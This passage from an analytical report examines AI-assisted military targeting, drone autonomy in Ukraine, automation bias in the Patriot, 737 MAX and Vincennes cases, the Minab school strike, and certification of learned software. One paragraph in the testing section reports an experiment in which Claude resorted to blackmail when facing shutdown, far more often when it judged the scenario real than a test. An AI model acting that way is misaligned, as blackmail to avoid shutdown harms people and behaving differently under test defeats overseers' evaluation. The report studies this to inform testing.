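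The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill, and is between 1.4-fold and 2.7-fold when compared with a highly skilled operator. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting beginners hit as often as experts, which matters a great deal to an army short of trained pilots. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average, or about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine.

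Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a success rate above 80 per cent for Ukraine's Hornet drone, a figure from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel has no reason to advertise the drone, though it may want to alarm its own side. It is also unlikely to know how many Hornets Ukraine launched.

Soldiers disagree about how useful the aids are. A pilot with the call sign Mex said he could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without one, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which retells a Reuters report. But an operator called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. In the same article, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, rated Russia's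 fibre-optic drones as far more effective. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. None of these figures gives the share of drones that hit the wrong thing, which matters most to the dispute over delegation.

### Whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper, says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and does everything else itself, and that Russia has come closest. But it later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", and uses this to argue that the United States should start experimenting.

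Both statements can be true if "fully autonomous" means something narrower in the second. For instance, a weapon can meet the US directive's definition even if people plan its route and choose the area. But CSIS does not draw this distinction, and a reader who sees only the second statement will think Russia is further ahead than the first indicates.

The main evidence concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence agency described on 9 June 2025. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated this claim as unconfirmed. The drone was past the prototype stage. One Ukrainian observer put its use at 30 to 50 flights a day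 in May 2025, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

CSIS's report on Russia says that the V2U drone is "likely" fully autonomous. Wrecks from June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment. If the later drones flew without any, no operator could have approved or stopped their attacks. This does not prove that they chose their own targets, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio, as a cruise missile can. The V2U also reportedly carried a neural network that recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, which is stronger evidence that it chose its own targets.

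CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then struck. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group, but a person may have redirected the drones. The attack came months before the first wrecks without modems, and operators of the early version could take manual control, according to Kohanets in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. CSIS suggests that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from pictures.

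Video of an attack is not good evidence of autonomy. The Russian manufacturer ZALA reported that its Lancet drones had hit fast-moving Ukrainian boats. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought that a person, rather than software, had steered the final approach.

A better-documented strike took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts said that an unencrypted computer on board held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out a propane tank by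 itself.

Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed what they were, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

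Even if the account is right, Russia could argue that the drone was semi-autonomous under the American definition, since a person had picked one petrol station and left only the choice of tank to the machine. The drone fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon more easily, because a match with a stored target profile was meant to trigger the strike. The deaths don't show that the software mistook a person for a tank. A person had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone exploded short of its target after failing to get around a building.

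Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CSIS's report on Russia also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether this case was the first depends on how much proof is needed to call a case documented.

*Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) retells a New Scientist article about a Ukrainian trial roughly two years earlier. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area near Bakhmut, then found and attacked targets there. Soldiers later found destroyed equipment and dead Russians. This is a developer's account of his own field, and the wreckage does not establish which weapon caused it. Meduza reports that by August 2026 Ukraine was also testing software that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

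Russia has probably used drones that make the final choice of target when nobody can stop them. How often they choose correctly is unknown. Both sides used machine vision on a large scale only to keep tracking a target that an operator had already chosen.

### One picture for many drones and crews

Each drone's model covers only what that drone can sense, but Ukraine's Delta software combines many such views into a shared map. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in reports from drones, commercial satellites, microphones, electronic-warfare sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who write to a chatbot. Crews use it to see friendly and enemy positions, watch live video, exchange messages and keep their drones out of one another's way. CSIS says Ukraine's roughly 400 types of drone would be unmanageable without a common system.

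A shared picture is a state estimate for a whole front, and it can be wrong in ways that a single drone's estimate cannot. Suppose a crew thinks there is an even chance that a shape under some trees is a tank, and that a sighting is four times as likely if there is a tank as if there is not. One sighting raises the probability to 80 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to 94. If the second report is only another crew repeating the first sighting, the probability should stay at 80. Software that merges reports has to recognise such copies, or it will count the same sighting twice. It also has to give less weight to old reports of anything that can move.

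Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, software that civilians developed to coordinate reconnaissance and strikes. CSIS says Delta and Glaz/Groza succeeded because they originated among front-line users. The US military's closest counterpart, Maven, began as a tool for intelligence and targeting.

People still decide whether to attack in this arrangement. Delta helps them find a target and see which drones are nearby, and a commander orders the strike. People made that decision even in Ukraine's first assault without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, when they steered dozens of ground robots and drones by remote control. CSIS expects software like Delta to eventually choose targets and weapons itself, and would then class it as a weapon.

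Software already influences what commanders see. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in some work with intercepted audio and text. A commander who approves a strike may therefore be judging a selection that software made from material no person has read.

Delta also depends on the radio links that jamming cuts. A drone that flies without a link is harder to stop, but it receives no updates from the shared map, such as a report that civilians have taken shelter beside its target.

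## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

All three positions on delegation rely at some point on a person noticing a machine's mistake in time and acting on it. Official inquiries into the Patriot, Boeing 737 MAX and USS *Vincennes* disasters explain how trained people failed to prevent them.

### Patriot: one symbol and one minute

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew. According to the British board of inquiry, the Tornado's flight path matched the battery's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators saw the symbol for such a missile, apparently coming straight at them. The battery queried the jet's identification equipment and got no reply, probably because it had lost power. The operators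 had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence and fired.

The board found the criteria much too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, not just those Iraq might use. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had little access to other units' information about the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The operators were supposed to check the machine, but nearly all their evidence came from it.

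Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software, an approach that makes sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

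### Why most alarms can be false

When hostile tracks are this rare, even an accurate detector is wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose that software watches 100,000 tracks, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile. It catches 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

- of the 100 hostile tracks, it flags 99;
- of the 99,900 other tracks, it flags 999.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms (9 per cent) are correct. An operator who fired at every alarm would shoot at about ten harmless aircraft for each hostile one. The table below varies the share of hostile tracks (the base rate) and keeps the detector's error rates the same.

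| Hostile tracks | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 2% |

An operator who trains on simulated missile raids, where half the tracks are hostile, learns that alarms are almost always right. Trusting alarms that much is dangerous when most aircraft in the area are friendly, because a larger share of the alarms will be false.

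A second report helps only if it is independent of the first, as with the sightings on Ukraine's shared map. If another sensor with the same error rates also flags the track, the chance that the track is hostile rises from 9 to 91 per cent. Looking at the same symbol again leaves the chance at 9 per cent.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one faulty sensor and many alarms

The pilots of the 737 MAX had more evidence than the Patriot operators, but much of it was confusing. A software function called MCAS lowered the jet's nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as if the jet were close to a stall.

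The pilots felt the control column shake, saw warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and had to keep pulling the nose up. No warning mentioned MCAS, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control less than 12 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died.

A different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move part of the tail, and they landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that this crew's maintenance report did not mention switching off the motor, so the next pilots did not learn what had worked.

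The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, had a better chance of diagnosing the fault, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, but the jet was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. The motor's power later came back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

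Boeing had counted on pilots as a safeguard, assuming they would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, which made the test easier than the real emergency.

### USS *Vincennes*: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner climbing steadily and picked up its civilian transponder code. Crew members still identified it as an F-14 fighter, and some then called out that it was descending and speeding up. The captain, who was also directing the fight with the gunboats, decided to fire less than four minutes after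 learning of a possible threat.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traced the mistaken identity partly to a military transponder code that an operator had probably picked up from another aircraft at the airfield. Fogarty attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and expectation, as Arkin later did. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read successive numbers off a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

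In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the shooting down of the airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The inquiry supports the weaker claim that Aegis recorded the right altitude and code, but crew members assigned the identity. Either way, teaching the crew to distrust Aegis would not have saved the airliner.

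### What experiments on automation bias have measured

Accident reports cannot show how often supervision fails, because inquiries rarely examine the mistakes that operators catch. Experiments can measure the failure rate, at least for simple tasks.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then identified ten aircraft under time limits of seven or ten seconds. In most trials, they next received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among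 people with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions about AI correctly, so the experiment is a poor guide to how real experts behave.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier trials, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

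Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy trials each, and AI advice in four trials out of nine, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of *any* kind, close to the 516 in the analysis. The civilian numbers match similarly. The count therefore seems to include people who were already right, received AI advice that agreed with them and kept their answer.

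The lower rate of automation bias among cadets seems more reliable, though it comes from volunteers sorting pictures with no lives at stake. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine raises no alarm. Ten pictures are too few for anyone to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

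Better software can make its supervisors worse at catching its mistakes. If a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people miss 8 per cent of its errors, 0.8 per cent of all decisions end up wrong. If an improved machine is wrong only 1 per cent of the time but people now miss half of its errors, the total is 0.5 per cent. The improvement is still worth having, but it is much smaller than the tenfold drop in the machine's own error rate.

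### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The US military has used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven, the main software, which was built largely by the data company Palantir. Maven puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024, Central Command, the headquarters running the war, was feeding it 179 sources. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite pictures, and analysts are supposed to check the AI's labels. A user can pick a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result in the same program. Anthropic's Claude has supplied the language-model features, which let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English.

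Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece citing Reuters, says the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran, almost all with Maven's support. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its figures measure speed and output, but none gives the share of targets that were correct.

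The US military does not appear to have published how long people spent reviewing each target. A team of 20 people, each working 12 hours, would have about 14 minutes of working time for each of 1,000 targets. This calculation mainly shows how little attention such a small team could give each target, since Central Command surely had more staff and officials had been preparing possible targets for years. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

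The Israeli army called the published figures on its Lavender software baseless, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of human reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media say 182. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry found US forces were likely responsible. By July, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official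 told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site.

The school building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall was built between it and the base between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website, Air Force Times reports. An analyst questioned the site's military label as early as 2019, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target. Central Command officers then created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

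AI's part in the mistake is much less certain. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials have said Maven helped them identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign, but that doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. Bloomberg reported that it had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation also told Bloomberg that heavy reliance on AI was one of several failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

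Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people rather than AI. Semafor also notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Both accounts could be right. Software that ranks sites from a database may well recommend a school if the database lists it as a naval base, and a person who checks the recommendation against the same database will approve it. Comparing old and new satellite pictures would have provided independent evidence, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

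The idea that Claude chose the school has less support. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Even if The Decoder's figure is right, it does not show that the school was among those targets.

Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, Minab resembles the *Vincennes* more than the Patriot cases, since people had a correct warning and did not use it. They also had many locations to check, because the military had reportedly added hundreds to its lists of potential targets in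 the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not show whether this person had a realistic chance of spotting the mistake. The investigation's findings reached Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The report does not appear to have been published by early December.

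Faster targeting would lead to more wrong strikes even if AI introduced no new kind of error. If one target record in 1,000 is badly out of date and nobody notices, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one every ten days on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit one every day. Lawfare similarly argues that AI multiplies the effects of bad data, and that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment.

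### Training, delay and displayed uncertainty

The West Point results suggest that training may help, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it made the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI than the civilians and scored 77 per cent in practice, against the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took the test three years later. The Patriot crew had completed their training too, and their case suggests that exercises should include false alarms at realistic rates, which would mean long sessions in which almost every track is harmless.

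Showing operators how uncertain a system is could help them decide when to trust it, but only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the instructions described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets gave extra trust to an adviser that was no more accurate.

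The Cove proposes that operators read out the software's confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data before a commander approves a strike. It also proposes that they flag suspect data and that riskier attacks need a second officer's approval. It offers these as suggestions for units to try and gives no test results. A score of 0.94 could mislead if it means that the software recognises 94 per cent of hostile tracks, because most of its alarms may still be false. A second officer adds little by reading the same screen. If CNN's sources are right, the Minab planners had warnings about old data and ignored them to save time.

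The British board's reasoning suggests that a forced delay might have saved the Tornado. A delay would be useless to a ship with 18 seconds to stop a missile. A building will usually still be there after an hour spent comparing satellite pictures, so the argument for speed is weak for such a strike. The opinion piece on a "civilian stop rule" proposes a mandatory pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. That would come too late for the first victims but could keep the same bad data from killing more people. None of this evidence measures how many wrong strikes a delay would prevent. Time alone is also not enough, since the doubts about the Minab site were already about seven years old.

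People need to use any extra time to look for independent evidence. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users think critically about a machine's output and verify it themselves. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Verification also takes staff. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. In 2022 the Pentagon had launched a wider programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, but it ended the programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

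By September Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work well if the software compares old records with recent satellite images, which would have shown a wall and a playground at Minab. Someone would still have to stop the strike when the software raised an alert.

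## Testing and certifying systems that learn

If supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, safety depends more on what engineers can show about the machine before anyone uses it. The simplest method is to run the system many times and count its failures, which works well for common failures but is impractical for very rare ones.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every hour of flight. The chance that it gets through N hours without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the system gets through anyway, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is lower than p. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, very nearly,

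highest plausible failure rate = 3 / N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Regulators advise that a failure that could destroy a large airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft flying day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
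| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A single failure during testing would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary flight software in 1993.

The formula also holds only if the system and its operating conditions stay the same. Strictly, every software update restarts the count, which is one reason the X-62A flights are weak evidence about any single agent. An enemy who looks for weaknesses makes the problem worse, because the system then has no fixed failure rate to measure.

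Language models add another problem, because they may behave differently when they conclude that they are being tested. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment with simulated scenarios in which AI models faced being shut down. Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was a test. The experiment involved only text, but a tester who saw only the cases Claude judged to be tests would have underestimated the blackmail rate in those it judged real by a factor of more than eight.

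Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, so a developer could in principle run three billion of them. But the result would be only as good as the simulator, and the simulator used to train the Delft racing drone predicted lap times well but crashes poorly.

### Tracing each line of code to a requirement

Because flight hours alone cannot show that software is safe, aviation regulators also examine how manufacturers make it. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, a manufacturer writes down what the software must do, shows which code carries out each requirement, and explains any code that isn't tied to a requirement. Suppose one requirement is to warn the pilot below 500 feet unless the landing gear is down. A reviewer can find the line that does this, read it, and test it with the gear up and down, above and below 500 feet.

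This process removes many opportunities for error, but it does not produce an estimate of the failure rate. The main evidence that it works is the good safety record of the airliners that depend on it.

A neural network breaks the chain of traceability from requirements to code. Its code is mostly multiplications and additions, much like any other network's, and its behaviour depends on weights that training produced. Nobody can identify a single weight that issues the warning at 500 feet. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, identifies this as the gap in current certification, because a machine produces the detailed design and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the function needs.

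EASA's proposed remedy is "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training (Aviation Today, 2021). For a network that recognises runways, an inspector would check whether the training pictures include snow, dusk and worn markings, whether they are labelled correctly, and how well the network performs on new pictures. EASA regarded generalising from sampled data to real operations as the main challenge. A perfect score on 3,000 new pictures suggests an error rate below one in 1,000, but only for pictures of the same kind.

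### What civil regulators are ready to accept

No finished civil standard yet covers the development of learned aircraft software. These are the three main efforts:

| Document | Latest status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not responded by September | AI that assists people or acts under their oversight | Reinforcement learning, generative AI, operation without human oversight |
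| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Plans and priorities for approving AI | Requirements that an applicant could meet |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Draft; publication due 31 December 2026 | Networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen | Reinforcement learning, learning in service, the most critical functions |

EASA plans to issue its rules in two parts. The first sets general standards for data, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation. According to Ryan, that proposal had not appeared by September. In June, EASA extended the draft of its non-binding guidance to cover reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

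The FAA's roadmap separates *learned* AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency wants to proceed in small steps and build on industry standards, so the joint SAE and EUROCAE document is important in both the United States and Europe.

That document is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot on it drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft. The standard does not cover human factors or information security, and the separate reports on those topics are also unfinished.

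Aviation grades software from A to E by the worst effect of a failure, and the draft allows nothing more critical than level C. A level C failure might greatly increase the crew's workload but should not bring the aircraft down. For large aircraft, guidance allows failures this serious about once in 100,000 hours, a rate that testers could check by flying 100 aircraft for four months. The draft's limit is therefore roughly the point beyond which flight testing becomes impractical, though this may be a coincidence, since the committee's stated reason is caution about a new technology. A neural network that replaced the ACAS X table would probably be too critical to qualify.

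Reinforcement learning is missing partly because the usual checks do not fit it. A picture of a runway has a correct label, but it may take a minute to find out whether a turn in a dogfight was good or bad. The agent's actions also determine which situations it meets next, so data recorded with one policy may not represent what another will encounter. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an established method for arguing that a learned component is safe, because the original covers only training on labelled examples. The paper demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. EUROCAE expects to finish its own study of the gaps in June 2027.

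### Proving what a network will do

For some networks, engineers can replace sampling with a proof that covers every input in a given range. This is formal verification. A tiny network shows how it works:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The network y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has two units, each of which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose y must never exceed 1 when x lies between 0 and 3. Two cases are enough to prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero and y equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is larger, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

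The number of cases to check in a neural network can double with every unit, because each unit can be either on or off. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford, examined 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks compressed a table of about two gigabytes into less than three megabytes. Each had 300 units, which allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

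The Reluplex program searches for an input that makes the neural network break a requirement. It first ignores the rule that each unit is either on or off, solves the simpler equations that remain, and then repairs the units whose values violate the rule. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only if the repairs keep failing. If the search finishes without finding such an input, none exists.

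One requirement was that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied. It also found that most of the networks checked against another requirement sometimes broke it, by making "clear of conflict" the worst-rated option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. A few searches ran out of time. A successor called ReluVal, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, was about 200 times faster on average.

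These proofs concern one decision at a time, and a series of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision. Stanley Bak and a colleague tested this in 2022 by simulating the same prototype networks over whole encounters. They found collisions even though they assumed that sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed every instruction instantly and that the intruder flew straight. Because the networks were a research prototype, the result does not show whether the version that aircraft carry has the same problem, but it does show why anyone offered a "verified" network should ask which requirements the proof covers.

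A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while an aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Rounding can change the outcome. When Lockheed's dogfighting agent ran on a different graphics processor, it lost some fights it had previously won.

Writing the requirement to be proved is the harder problem. Engineers can express "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody can specify every camera image that shows a man surrendering. For image networks, researchers usually prove something narrower, such as that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture will not change its label. That proof does not cover larger changes, like a tarpaulin placed over a truck.

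### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime assurance does not require proving anything about the network. The F-16's automatic pull-up system works on a similar principle, as does the safety system that let test pilots fly unproven agents in the X-62A.

Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary, and a monitor takes control from its learned controller if it gets too close. The drone flies at 20 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/2a = 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres. The monitor therefore has to take control 60 metres from the boundary. The learned controller can do anything before that point, so engineers need to verify only this calculation, the position sensor and the brakes.

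This also makes testing more practical. If the controller heads for the boundary once in 1,000 hours and the monitor fails once in a million takeovers, the drone will cross the boundary once in a billion hours. Testers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours of flight and the second with three million trials of the monitor, many of them on a test bench, though both would be expensive.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. If a jammer shifts the drone's estimated position by 100 metres, the controller will fly the drone across the boundary, and a monitor that uses the same estimate will not detect the crossing. A separate position sensor or a wider margin would help, though a wider margin would cause more needless interruptions.

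Somebody must also define the safe region that a monitor enforces, and this can be circular when the system is choosing targets. Arkin's "ethical governor", for example, can protect civilians only if it recognises them. But a monitor can enforce the ICRC's limits on area, time and number of strikes with little more than a position sensor, a clock and a counter. Engineers could show beforehand that the weapon will keep to those limits, although the limits would not make the software better at telling a bus from an army truck.

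### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

Civil certification does not cover weapons, and the US Department of Defense (DoD) approves its own. DoD Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024), in force since December 2024, requires testers to keep a dataset that the developers never see. This dataset must share no examples with the training data, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Test plans must take into account that training twice on the same data can produce different networks.

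Testers must also try to deceive the system and corrupt its data. They must check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it, which the Patriot crews failed to do. After the system enters service, a monitoring plan must identify changes that require new tests.

The manual's written requirements are demanding, but they do not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". DoD plans to extend the manual to these types when test procedures for them mature. For now, it excludes agents that learned air combat in a simulator and the language models inside Maven. The draft civil standard also excludes reinforcement learning.

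The armed forces still have to test such systems. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons regardless of how they were built, and the Pentagon has published guidebooks on test methods. One on AI, from February 2025 (DoD, 2025), has chapters on formal methods and on simulation for machine learning. Another, from September (DoD, 2025), recommends runtime assurance and adversarial testing for autonomous systems. Guidebooks leave more to each programme's judgement than a manual does, so two programmes with similar agents could produce very different evidence.

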